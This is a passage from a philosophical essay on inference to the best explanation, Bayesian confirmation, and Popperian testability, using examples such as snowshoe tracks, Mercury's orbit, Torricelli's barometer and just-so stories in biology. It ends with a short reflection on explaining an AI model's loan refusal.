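His answer describes well how Einstein's confidence could grow. But a student may learn about the theory and its treatment of Mercury in the same lecture, so she never has an opinion about the theory before knowing that it entails the shift. The shift seems to support the theory for her too. The first answer therefore looks better suited to explaining how strongly a fact supports an explanation, though it is hard to say what people would otherwise have believed.

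### Likely and lovely explanations

Bayes' rule has no term for explanation, and a fact can support a hypothesis that does not explain it. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, imagines that Jones has an infection. Before this is known, the probability that he touched infected matter is 1%, and the probability that his blood contains antibodies is 10%. Given Lange's other figures, learning of the infection raises these to 2% and 40%. The infection supports the antibody hypothesis more, even though the antibodies would be a result of the infection and the contact would explain it.

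Lipton's distinction between likely and lovely explanations helps in asking whether being a good explanation gives a hypothesis any support of its own. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is likely but not lovely. Lange's example of the reverse is the sizes of the sun and the moon. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and on average about 400 times as far away, so they look nearly the same size from the earth. A common cause would be a lovelier explanation of this match than coincidence, but the evidence favours coincidence.

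Lipton thought that explanations are lovelier when they cover more types of phenomena, are more precise, give more information about mechanisms, unify facts that seemed unrelated or simplify our picture of the world. He suggested that people use loveliness to estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, and did not want to add anything to the rule itself. When people think through how a cause would produce its effect, they get an idea of how likely the effect would be with and without the cause.

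It is less clear whether people do this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. It also cites work by Igor Douven in which participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. Whether loveliness helps or misleads people may depend on the setting.

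### Whether explaining adds further support

Van Fraassen attacked the more ambitious view that a hypothesis should get extra probability, beyond what Bayes' rule gives it, for explaining the evidence well. He argued that anyone who follows this policy can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a woman gives E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.6 if E is true. But she plans to raise H to 0.8 if she learns E, because H would explain E so well. A bookmaker who knows her plan pays her £60 today for a promise to pay him £100 if H is true, and they agree to cancel the deal if E turns out to be false. She also bets him £5 at even odds that E is true. If they then learn E, he sells her a promise of £100 if H is true for £80, which she now thinks is a fair price. The two promises cancel out, so she loses £20 on them and wins £5 on the side bet, a net loss of £15.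 If E is false, she loses £5. She loses money in both cases, although she thought each bet was fair when she made it.

Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. For example, a rule that gives a bonus for explanation might on average reach a high probability for the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule does. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for the bonus depend on how the world happens to be. The betting argument does not affect Lipton's suggestion, because he awards no bonus.

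Van Fraassen also argued that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true because it has more ways of being false. This is clearly right when one theory adds a claim to another, but much less clear when the theories compete. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, compare his argument with the sceptical argument that nobody should ever add beliefs because doing so always increases information. The comparison suggests that van Fraassen's argument proves too much. The finder who concludes that someone walked by also has more information than before, and she is right to be confident in her conclusion.

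A later argument does without both bets and information. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, consider the statement X, "if H and E were both true, H would explain E". They claim that for someone who already knows E, learning X makes no difference to H:

P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

They support this with an example about smoking, which Roche and Sober (2014) simplify in *Explanatoriness and evidence*. A survey of people over 50 shows that those with lung cancer were heavy smokers much more often than the group as a whole. Someone who knows this hears that Joe Camel, who was not in the survey, has lung cancer. If, say, 80% of the patients in the survey had smoked heavily, she should be about 80% confident that Joe did too. She then learns that smoking causes lung cancer, so if Joe smoked, that would explain his illness. Roche and Sober argue that she should stay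 at 80%, because the proportion of smokers among the patients is the same as before.

The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes. If he were right, smoking would not explain the cancer, but 80% would still be the right estimate for Joe, given the same survey. Other evidence can decide between the two hypotheses. Persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cases if smoking causes cancer, but not if Fisher's gene does.

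Roche and Sober also note that if E raises the probability of H, then H raises the probability of E, so each is evidence for the other. Explanation works in only one direction. The galaxy's recession explains its red shift, for example, but the red shift doesn't explain the recession.

McCain and Poston objected that one example cannot establish a general claim. They thought general relativity became more probable when scientists discovered that it explains the shift in Mercury's orbit. Roche and Sober answered that a scientist who has already taken into account that the theory entails the shift should not raise the theory's probability again on learning that it also *explains* the shift. If she had not known about the entailment, as in Garber's account, then discovering the entailment is what raised the theory's probability.

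McCain and Poston's other example is an urn that contains a thousand red and blue "x-spheres". Sally and Tom watch ten random draws, five of each colour, and both estimate a 0.5 probability that the next sphere will be blue. Sally also knows that x-spheres explode unless there are equal numbers of each colour. After ten more draws, all blue, Tom changes his estimate and Sally keeps hers. McCain and Poston concluded that her explanation made her estimate more resilient. Roche and Sober attributed the resilience to what she knows about explosions and denied that having an explanation adds anything.

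In *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston respond that knowing about the explosions is the same as having the explanation. They agree that learning X should not raise the probability of H a second time, but say this is because the likelihood, P(E | H), already includes the explanatory facts. They think the equation rules out only counting the same facts twice.

Both sides therefore agree that once the finder of the tracks has settled on 0.8 and 0.001, she should not add a bonus because the walker explains the tracks. They disagree about whether explanation was involved in settling on those numbers. McCain and Poston seem right that it was, since it is hard to see how she could have reached 0.8 without thinking about how snowshoes leave prints. But thinking about those causes did not require her to judge how much understanding the walker would provide.

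In *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, Climenhaga goes further and argues that the equation fails even for smoking and cancer, because the cancer is evidence of smoking only if there is an explanatory connection between them. If the pattern in the survey were pure chance, Joe's illness would indeed be no evidence about his habits. But Fisher's gene would also connect the two, without the smoking explaining the cancer. The evidence therefore depends on there being some reason for the pattern, but that reason need not be that H explains E.

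One can also accept the equation and keep inference to the best explanation. Cabrera (2018), in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, argues that Roche and Sober's result, even if correct, does not make such inference incompatible with Bayesian reasoning. If loveliness only helps people estimate probabilities, as Lipton suggested, it need not itself be evidence.

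### Lange's objection and alternative

Lange thinks Lipton concedes too much in his compromise. If loveliness is only a sign of a high prior probability or a high likelihood, it is never itself a reason to believe anything. Lange also argues, with an example from astronomy, that the compromise treats the same explanatory defect in two different ways.

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest, and so closest to the earth, when they are opposite the sun in the sky. In Copernicus's model, this is because the earth and the planet both go round the sun, so they are closest when the earth passes between the sun and the planet, whatever their speeds. In Ptolemy's model, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre goes round the earth. The planet is closest at the right moment only if its small circle turns at exactly the rate at which the sun goes round the earth, and this has to hold separately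 for each of the three planets. Copernicus's explanation is lovelier because it does not require this suspicious match.

Under Bayes' rule, Ptolemy's model can lose support through either its likelihood or its prior probability. If the model leaves the speeds open, its likelihood is low because the observed pattern is very improbable given the model. If the model includes the right speeds, its likelihood is 1, but its prior probability is low because so few combinations of speeds would work. Lange objects that the model is unlovely for the same reason in both versions, so a good account should locate the defect in the same place.

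The difference may be only in whether the pattern's improbability is counted in the likelihood or in the prior. Suppose the open model has a prior probability of 0.6 and one combination of speeds in a thousand gives the right pattern. Prior times likelihood is then 0.6 × 0.001 for the open model and 0.0006 × 1 for the tuned one. The products are equal because the tuned model is just the open model together with the pattern. Lange accepts that the compromise gives the right answer here, but he objects that it does so for the wrong reason, since the unloveliness itself contributes nothing to the result.

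In Lange's own account, an explanation's loveliness can count in its favor without any bonus. Suppose several people fall ill with the same unusual symptom, and doctors discover that they all ate the same tainted food. This discovery makes it a little more probable that another, similar outbreak also has a common cause. According to Lange, it can even slightly support Copernicus's theory. A period of about 365 days appears in Ptolemy's treatment of planet after planet, and Copernicus traces every appearance to one cause, the earth's orbit.

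In Lange's argument, the hypothesis implies that the fact has a certain kind of explanation. Discovering that a similar fact has an explanation of that kind makes it more probable that the first fact does too. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis then also becomes more probable, provided that the discovery has no other bearing on it.

On Lange's account, no quality makes every explanation better. Simplicity may be a good sign in physics, but Lange quotes Francis Crick's warning that it often misleads in biology, where evolution could build only on what was already there. In *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (2023), Lange argues that Roche and Sober have not shown that there is nothing special about explanatoriness. His account is probably the most defensible version of the claim that explaining well is a reason for belief. Its drawback is that loveliness gives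 an explanation no support in a field where nobody yet knows what sort of explanation to expect.

### The best of a bad lot

People can rank only the explanations they have thought of. Van Fraassen therefore objected that inference to the best explanation may select only "the best of a bad lot", even if people rank the candidates perfectly. The inference is reliable only if the true explanation is usually among the candidates, and he saw no reason to think that people have a special gift for coming up with it.

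The figure of 0.001 in the snow example is risky to rely on. Suppose that, unknown to the finder, the council has a machine that packs down footpaths and leaves the same pattern as snowshoes. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance that the machine, rather than a walker, had crossed the field, and that it would leave visible tracks as often as a walker would. The probability of a walker is then just under 0.5 instead of 0.99. The finder's comparison still favours the walker over the monkey as strongly as before, but it does not account for a rival explanation she has not considered.

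She could complete the list by adding "none of the above", so that one of the candidates must be true. But "none of the above" is too vague for anyone to say how probable it makes the tracks, or how good an explanation it would be.

The usual reply is that the best explanation must also be good enough, as Lipton requires, or satisfactory, as Alan Musgrave requires. This allows the finder to infer nothing if all her candidates are poor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet provided a criterion for "good enough". Lange also points out that a hypothesis can be good enough as an explanation, in that it would explain the fact well if true, without being probable enough to accept. The walker would explain the tracks very well whether or not the council has a machine.

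Theo Kuipers preferred the weaker conclusion that the candidate that best explains the evidence is closer to the truth than the others. This avoids moving from a comparison to an absolute verdict, but the finder still cannot infer from it whether anyone walked across the field. Tešić, Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Confirmation by Explanation*, claim that their Bayesian model can answer the bad-lot objection and still give the best explanation significant extra support under certain conditions. However, any Bayesian answer has to assign a probability to the evidence on the assumption that every candidate is false, and the finder got that probability wrong.

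### The best explanation and the only explanation

The footpath machine also gives the snow example a serious rival explanation. John Norton, the philosopher who wrote *The Material Theory of Induction*, found that the example lacked one. His own examples include the faint background radiation that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected, which is now standard evidence for the Big Bang.

The mere existence of background radiation gave the Big Bang little support, although popular accounts treat the inference as immediate. Almost any theory of the universe would predict some background radiation, since it must allow for electrically charged matter if there are to be stars. Physicists spent years establishing that the radiation had a particular thermal form, and they then had to argue in detail that the competing theories could not produce it. This more specific fact strongly supported the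 Big Bang because it was hard to explain if the Big Bang had not happened.

Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, concludes that inference to the best explanation is not a legitimate way to reason and that scientists should aim to infer the *only* explanation. Following Alexander Bird, he sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. The fact has some explanation.
2. The candidates are the only potential explanations of it.
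3. Evidence and established theory rule out all of the candidates except one.
4. Therefore that one explains the fact and should be accepted.

Woodward compares explanation to prediction. A simple test that accurately predicted a disease from a few genes would be extremely valuable, but that is no reason to think that a given test is accurate. Likewise, the understanding a hypothesis would provide if true is a reason to investigate it, but not to accept it.

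In an earlier version of the paper, Woodward (2024) reinterprets two standard examples of inference to the best explanation. Darwin wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so well. Woodward takes him to mean that no other theory explaining them is true. For instance, traits without a function counted against separate creation because they conflicted with it, however much understanding it would otherwise have provided. The physicist J. J. Thomson, who showed that cathode rays consist of charged particles, wrote that he could see "no escape" from that conclusion. This also sounds more like ruling out alternatives than comparing the merits of explanations.

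This account describes the scientific cases well, but it does not remove the bad-lot problem. The second premise states that the list of candidates is complete, which is what van Fraassen doubted. The first premise can also fail. For example, the matching apparent sizes of the sun and the moon probably have no common explanation, so someone who insisted on one would be mistaken. Woodward's version has the advantage of making both premises explicit, so a critic can challenge them.

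Eliminating a rival usually requires evidence other than the fact being explained. The tracks fit the machine and the walker equally well, so the finder cannot learn from them which one made them. If she rings the council and hears that the machine has been in the garage since Friday, the probability of a walker returns to about 0.99. Einstein's explanation of the shift in Mercury's orbit had a similar rival. Hugo von Seeliger attributed the shift to the gravity of the thinly spread matter near the sun that causes a faint glow in the night sky. As Norton observes, Einstein's theory could not have survived, however elegant it was, if there had been enough of that matter, and the shift could not be used to determine how much there was.

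## Testability and independent evidence

The finder of the tracks could rule out the council's machine by ringing the council, because the call gave her evidence that did not come from the tracks. Popper (1983) argued in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that an explanation is satisfactory only if we can look for such independent evidence. Many, but not all, self-evidencing explanations meet this requirement.

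### Neptune's anger

In Popper's example, someone asks why the sea is rough today and is told that Neptune is angry. Asked for evidence of the anger, the other speaker points to the rough sea and adds that the sea is always rough when Neptune is angry. Popper found this unsatisfactory because the only evidence for the explanans is the explanandum. He called such explanations ad hoc and "almost circular". He treated circularity as a matter of degree, with "the sea is rough because it is rough" as the extreme case. To avoid this, an explanans must have testable consequences besides the explanandum, and checking one of these is an independent test.

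The snowshoe explanation can be tested, even though the tracks it explains are also the only evidence for it so far. If a walker on snowshoes passed, his tracks should continue beyond the hedge and end at a door or a road, the distance between them should suit a human leg, and somebody nearby should own snowshoes, which may still be wet. The man who blames Neptune mentions nothing else that would be true if the god were angry. People could have tested his explanation if he had said that Neptune's anger also turns the milk sour in every harbour.

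Popper wrote that there must be independent evidence for an explanans and then, as if this were the same requirement, that the explanans must be independently testable. Testability is the more lenient requirement, and the reasonable one. If the evidence had to exist already, every self-evidencing explanation in Hempel's sense would fail, including the one about hydrogen in the star. Requiring only that someone could look for the evidence allows the explanations about the star and the walker, but still rules out Neptune's anger unless someone says more about it.

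A testable explanation has further consequences that can reveal a mistake, but being testable does not make it more probable. The tracks multiplied the finder's odds on a walker by 800, and would have done so even if a blizzard had been about to bury every other trace. If the council had a machine, her figure of 0.001 was badly wrong. She could not have discovered this from the tracks in the field, but she would have by following them to the council's garage.

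A bad explanation can easily be given testable consequences by adding unrelated claims to it. Popper joined "the sea is rough today" to "these plums are juicy" and "all ravens are black". The combined statement entails that the sea is rough and can be tested on plums and ravens, but it doesn't explain why the sea is rough. To exclude such cases, Popper required explanations to use testable universal laws. "All ravens are black" is such a law, but the explanation doesn't use it, because the sea's roughness can be deduced without it. Hempel and Oppenheim likewise required that the deduction fail without the law. An independent test should therefore examine the part of the explanans that does the explaining.

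### Bamford's criticism of "ad hoc"

"Ad hoc" is Latin for "for this", and in ordinary speech an ad hoc measure is one adopted for a particular purpose. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, argued that Popper and his followers began with this meaning, calling a hypothesis ad hoc if its author *intended* it to explain only one fact, but slid to a much stronger one, calling it ad hoc if it *could* explain only one fact. Suppose a friend is late and you guess that her car has broken down. You made the guess only to explain her lateness, but if it is true, it may also explain the grease on her sleeve and why she knows a mechanic in a part of town she rarely visits.

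Bamford thought that even Neptune's anger has further consequences. If the god cannot be angry and placid at once, the sea cannot be rough in one place and calm in another, and a sailor could check this. Bamford also did not find the dialogue circular. The speaker offers the rough sea as evidence of the anger, but he never offers the anger as evidence that the sea is rough, which both men can see. If this exchange were circular, the same exchange with the correct explanation of the waves would be circular too. The same defence cleared the snowshoe tracks of circularity, and it works here too, so Neptune's anger is a poor explanation for reasons other than circularity.

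Bamford also claimed that a hypothesis can have no testable consequences beyond its explanandum only if the two are logically equivalent. Hardly any proposed hypotheses meet this condition, so he concluded that Popper was warning against something very rare. The first claim is too strong, because "The sea is rough, and an undetectable being is angry" is not equivalent to "the sea is rough", yet the addition has no observable consequences.

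People can also make a testable hypothesis untestable when evidence counts against it. If the sailor finds calm water round the headland, the believer in Neptune may say that the god is angry with only one fishing village. Bamford replied that somebody would then have to show that the new version was testable and did not face a similar objection. That demand is fair, and a believer who answers every failure with another exception cannot meet it, because he is left claiming only that Neptune is angry wherever the sea is rough.

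Popper accused Marxists of a similar retreat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that Marxism had made definite predictions, including that the first communist revolutions would happen in the most developed economies. When these predictions failed, its defenders could blame counter-revolutionaries without saying what the counter-revolutionaries had done or what to expect next. On this view, the fault lies in how people change a hypothesis after it fails, whatever the motive for proposing it.

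### Testable, tested, falsifiable, confirmed and verifiable

An explanation is testable if some possible observation would count against it. It is tested once somebody has tried to make such an observation, whatever the result. It is falsifiable, in Popper's strict sense, if the description of some possible observation would contradict it. It is confirmed if the evidence so far has made it more probable, which is much less than proving it. It is verifiable for a particular person if she can find out in practice whether it is true. Any two of these can come apart:

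| Claim and situation | Testable | Tested | Falsifiable | Confirmed | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person on snowshoes made the tracks; the finder has looked no further | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, by the finder |
| The council's machine made the tracks; the council says it was in the garage | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, by the finder |
| This coin lands heads exactly half the time in the long run; 1,000 tosses gave 503 heads | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
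| The model refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low; nobody has run it again | yes | no | yes | a little | not by the applicant |

The walker explanation is confirmed but has not been tested independently, as is usual for self-evidencing explanations. The coin explanation is testable but not falsifiable, because a thousand heads in a row would be strong evidence against it but would not contradict it. The bank could test the explanation in its letter by running the model again with a higher income, and a second refusal would contradict it. The applicant cannot run the model, so she cannot verify the explanation even though it is testable.

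The word "verifiable" has an older use in philosophy. In the 1920s and 1930s, the logical empiricists held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if it can in principle be verified. Popper objected, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this criterion excludes universal statements such as "all swans are white". Nobody can inspect every swan, but a single black one shows that the statement is false. One unicorn would verify "unicorns exist", but no amount of fruitless searching would contradict it. Popper also gave the example of "all human actions are selfish". Someone can suppose a selfish motive behind any act of kindness a critic describes.

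### Why strict falsification fails

Popper required only that a scientific theory be able, in principle, to conflict with an observation. He denied that anyone can conclusively prove such a theory false. Someone who sees a black swan, for example, may insist that it is not a swan because swans are white by definition. Popper therefore wanted people who propose a theory as scientific to say in advance what they would accept as refuting it.

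A more serious difficulty is that a theory usually yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's law of gravitation. The calculation also assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. The astronomers Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams rejected this assumption instead of Newton's law and worked out where such a planet would have to be. Observers found it in 1846 and called it Neptune. According to Bamford, the search took a few hours on each of two successive evenings.

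Neptune was ad hoc in the ordinary sense, because Leverrier and Adams posited it to explain the orbit of Uranus. But it was independently testable, since anyone with a good telescope and a star chart could look for it. Popper accepted this way of rescuing Newton's theory as legitimate, although he said that the orbit might have counted as a falsification. Bamford denied that the orbit falsified the theory even at first sight. Astronomers knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that the absence of another planet was only a convenient assumption.

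Claims about probabilities raise a different difficulty. In 1909, Ernest Rutherford's students fired small, positively charged alpha particles at thin gold leaf, and about one in twenty thousand bounced back. Rutherford later wrote that, on the atomic model he had accepted, this was almost as incredible as a fifteen-inch shell bouncing off tissue paper. Popper acknowledged that the result did not strictly contradict the model, but physicists still replaced it. If a theory makes a result improbable but not impossible, somebody has to decide how improbable it must be to count as a falsification. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) cite the arbitrariness of such thresholds as one reason to prefer a Bayesian account.

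In a Bayesian account, evidence counts for or against a hypothesis by degrees. Suppose a coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. This result is about 7.5 times as probable if the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads as it is if the coin is fair. It therefore multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis against the fair-coin hypothesis by about 7.5, and nobody has to set a number of heads that would refute the fair-coin hypothesis.

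The same approach shows how blame for a failed prediction can fall unequally. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's law a probability of 0.9 and gives the assumption that there is no unknown planet a probability of 0.6, and regards the two as independent. If both are true, Uranus cannot stray. Suppose also that it is equally likely to stray in each of the remaining cases:

law true, unknown planet: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36  
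law false, no unknown planet: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06  
law false, unknown planet: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

These add up to 0.46. When Uranus strays from its predicted orbit, the probability of the law falls from 0.9 to 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. The probability that there is no unknown planet falls from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13. The observation counts against both assumptions, but much more against the one that had less evidence to begin with. The numbers are only illustrative, and astronomers could disagree about them, but their disagreement would be about how good the evidence for each assumption was.

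### Torricelli's sea of air

A lift pump draws water from a well when someone raises a piston in a pipe. Seventeenth-century pump makers knew that it would not raise water more than about 34 feet. People had explained pumping by saying that nature abhors a vacuum, so water rises to fill the space under the piston, but this didn't explain the limit. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Galileo suggested that the abhorrence extends only to about 34 feet. His suggestion matches the pumps' limit only because he took the number from the pumps.

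His pupil Evangelista Torricelli proposed that people live at the bottom of a sea of air, and that the air has weight. As Hempel tells the story, the air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe, because no air under the piston pushes back. The water stops rising when its own pressure equals that of the air outside. Torricelli also had to infer the air's pressure from the height the water reached in the pumps. If the water had stopped at 50 feet, he would have concluded that the air presses harder, much as the astronomer would have calculated a higher speed from a larger red shift.

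Once he had the number, however, he could calculate something else. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of mercury only a fourteenth as high:

34 feet / 14 ≈ 2.4 feet

Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and stood it open end down in a bowl of mercury. The column dropped to about the height he expected. He had not used this result to form his explanation, and the column could easily have settled at a different height.

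The mercury did not rule out every version of the older explanation. Someone could have said that nature's abhorrence of a vacuum holds up a certain weight of liquid rather than a certain height, which would also account for the 2.4 feet of mercury. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about a mountain. There is less air overhead higher up, so the column should be shorter if Torricelli was right. The astronomer John Herschel pointed out in 1831 that the older explanation gave no reason to expect any difference between a mountain and a plain.

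Blaise Pascal planned this test in a letter to his brother-in-law, Florin Périer, in November 1647. In the extract in the University of Warsaw's *Physics of gases and phenomena of heat*, he asks for several trials on one day, with the same tube and the same mercury, at the bottom and the top of a high hill. Périer lived near the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and climbed it on 19 September 1648. The Linda Hall Library's *Florin Périer* describes how he first set up two tubes in a convent in Clermont and checked that the mercury stood at the same height in both. He left one there with a monk, who was to watch it for changes during the day, and carried the other up. At the summit, about 3,000 feet above the convent, the mercury stood three inches lower, a drop of about a tenth.

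The monk's tube guarded against another explanation, that the weather had changed the reading during the climb. Hempel adds that Périer took measurements at several heights on the way up and down, and that these also agreed with the prediction. By then people had good evidence for air pressure apart from the pumps, so Torricelli's explanation of the 34-foot limit was no longer self-evidencing in the strong sense.

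### Douglas on explanation and prediction

Hempel required an adequate explanation to be a potential prediction of the event it explains. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas proposed that an explanation is a cognitive tool that helps people generate new predictions. She did not revive the claim that explanation and prediction have the same structure. Torricelli's explanation led to predictions of other events, which is closer to what Douglas asked for. On her view, as Boge and Mosig describe it, an explanation that makes no testable predictions available is "scientifically suspect".

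The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig recount for a slightly different purpose, illustrates what such a tool can do. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. But the remedy still failed at times for more than a century. Some suppliers boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. People who knew only that lemons work could not predict these failures. In the 1930s, researchers identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents scurvy. Anyone who knew this could predict whether a juice would work by measuring its vitamin C content.

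Douglas's requirement is sensible for scientific explanations, which other people are supposed to be able to check, but it would be too strong as a condition on true explanations. The guest who switched off the hall light just before the timer did may have left no trace. Her action still explains the darkness, even if nobody can ever test that explanation. An explanation that makes no predictions is therefore better called "suspect" than "false", because other people have no way to show that the explainer is wrong.

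### Schupbach's measure of explanatory power

A prediction tests an explanation most sharply when rival explanations lead people to expect something else. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has described how this works, using a measure of explanatory power that he developed with Jan Sprenger. Boge and Mosig present it as follows, with the background evidence left out here for simplicity:

explanatory power of H for E = [P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not-E)]

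The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means H explains E perfectly, 0 means H is irrelevant to E, and −1 means H would have perfectly explained the absence of E.

Schupbach's example is Brownian motion. In the nineteenth century, the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from pollen moving about in water. One explanation was that living matter contains a vital force that moves it. Brown then put grains of inanimate material in water, and they moved too, as they should have if forces between the water's molecules caused the motion. If a vital force had caused it, the inanimate grains should have stayed still.

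In Schupbach's account, new evidence rules out one explanation in favour of another when three conditions hold. First, both explain the earlier evidence to some extent. Second, they compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Third, the favoured explanation has an explanatory power close to 1 for the new evidence, while the other has a power close to 1 for its absence. The new evidence is then almost certain under the favoured explanation and almost impossible under the other, so the favoured explanation gains probability and the other loses nearly all of it. The movement of inanimate grains ruled out the vital force in this way. It would not have ruled out currents in the water, which would carry dust as easily as pollen.

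Explanatory power in this sense is not the same as support. For the snowshoe walker, with a prior probability of 0.1, the tracks raise the probability to 0.989, and their absence would have lowered it to 0.022:

(0.989 − 0.022) / (0.989 + 0.022) ≈ 0.96

For the commuter's driver, who also had a prior probability of 0.1 of oversleeping, the late bus raises it only to 0.11. But a punctual bus would have lowered it to 0, because the bus cannot be on time if he overslept:

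(0.11 − 0) / (0.11 + 0) = 1

Any hypothesis that entails the fact it explains, and is not already impossible, has perfect explanatory power for that fact. The oversleeping hypothesis meets both conditions, but the fact it explains hardly supports it. The measure alone is therefore no guide to belief.

Schupbach's conditions require including the competing hypothesis, which makes the two cases look very different. The hypothesis that nobody on snowshoes crossed the field has an explanatory power of about 0.98 for the absence of tracks. The hypothesis that the driver got up on time has an explanatory power of only about 0.06 for a punctual bus, since his bus is usually late. The tracks therefore come close to ruling out the hypothesis that nobody on snowshoes crossed the field, but the late bus does not come close to ruling out that the driver got up on time.

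### Facts that people already knew

In *Prediction vs Explanation*, the economist David Friedman poses a puzzle about two theorists. The first constructs a theory that fits the results of ten experiments, then correctly predicts the results of ten more. The second constructs a different theory after seeing all twenty results. The theories disagree about the next experiment. Most people would trust the first theorist more, even though both theories fit all twenty results. Philosophers say that the first theorist predicted the last ten results, while the second only accommodated them.

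Popper's followers even claimed that a fact used to construct a theory cannot also support it. Bamford replied that two scientists could construct the same hypothesis from different facts. One constructs it to explain a first fact and then predicts a second. The other knows only the second fact, constructs the same hypothesis and predicts the first. Under the rule, each would count as evidence the fact that the other had to ignore. But they end up with the same hypothesis and the same two facts, so it is hard to see how the evidence could differ.

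The argument is convincing where the hypothesis is the same. In Friedman's puzzle the theories differ, and the order of events may indicate how good each one is. John Maynard Keynes thought it indicates what other evidence the theorist had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he pointed out that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, whereas a hypothesis built merely to fit the data lacks this support. On his view, the advantage comes entirely from that other reason and not from the date of the observation.

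Lipton suspected that theorists who already know a result will fudge their theory to fit it. They may add a convenient assumption that they would otherwise have rejected. A theorist who does not know the result cannot adjust her theory to fit it. Roger White thought, in a 2003 paper, that a successful prediction is evidence about the theorist's method, because without a reliable way of arriving at true theories she would need surprising luck to succeed, whereas someone who adjusts a theory until it fits would not.

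In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober identified the danger as overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit the errors along with the pattern. A curve with twenty adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any twenty points on a graph, provided that no point is directly above another. It will usually predict the next point badly, and a straight line that misses most of the points slightly may do much better. But someone who can see the data and both curves can judge directly whether one overfits, without asking which theorist saw which points first.

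These accounts agree more than they may seem to. Prior knowledge of a fact matters when the explainer could have adjusted the explanation to fit it, and when other people cannot see how much adjusting took place. Mercury's orbit was a hard test of Einstein's theory because, although he had known about the orbit for years, the theory contained no number that he could adjust to produce the missing 43 arcseconds. It was an easy test of Hugo von Seeliger's explanation because he could choose how much matter to place near the sun.

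People rarely have a complete record of how somebody arrived at a theory. Magnus and Douglas (2013), in *State of the field*, accept that predictive success is valuable only as a means, and that other assurances could in principle replace it. But they argue that scientists can rarely, if ever, obtain those assurances without it. This seems a good reason to prefer new predictions without treating old evidence as worthless.

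Popper described a case in which the explanandum becomes independent evidence. Under Kepler's third law, which Newton's theory explains, *a*³/*T*² is the same for every planet, where *a* is the planet's average distance from the sun and *T* is the time it takes to go round. In Newton's theory, this ratio is proportional to the mass of the sun plus the mass of the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio should be about 0.1% higher than that of a very light planet. Because Newton's theory corrects the law it explains, Popper concluded that it cannot be ad hoc. His argument is persuasive because astronomers could measure the 0.1% difference and nobody had built it into Kepler's law.

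### Just-so stories in biology

Biologists often explain a trait that exists today by the advantage it gave an animal's ancestors. The trait itself may be the main evidence for that advantage. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to colleagues who looked for such an advantage behind every trait. As Boge and Mosig summarise the criticism, a trait may have survived simply because it did too little harm for natural selection to remove it. But a biologist who tries hard enough can always think of some use for it. Critics call explanations invented this way "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and the camel got his hump.

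The objection resembles Popper's complaint about selfish motives. If one supposed advantage turns out not to exist, the biologist can propose another, so no observation counts against the general claim that every trait has a use. A particular explanation can still be testable, however. Boge and Mosig say that a hypothesis is testable if there are definable conditions under which people would reject it, and if it is precise enough for anyone to state those conditions. "The bird's behaviour helps it to feed" is hardly precise enough. But a biologist can calculate how long a bird should stay in one bush before flying to the next if selection has made it collect food as fast as possible. The answer depends on the distance between the bushes, so she can test the explanation by moving them and timing the birds.

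Calculations of this kind are called optimality models. In 1994, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober discussed cases in which such models had passed tests, and so showed that explanations by natural selection need not be just-so stories. Boge and Mosig leave open whether these successes also indirectly test the claim that selection explains nearly every trait. Neither one success nor one failure could settle so broad a claim. A better test would be to choose many traits without knowing how the models will fare, and to count the failures as well as the successes, because a biologist who replaces each failed model without reporting the failure will always have an explanation that fits, even if few of her predictions come true.

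## What a model's decision shows about the reasons for it

When a model refuses a loan, the refusal supports every explanation that predicts it, so it does little to show which one is correct. Finding out requires running the model on other inputs or looking inside it. Even then, incompatible explanations often still fit the evidence.

Researchers who study AI explanations do not seem to use Hempel's term "self-evidencing" to judge them. Applying it to model decisions is an inference from the philosophy.

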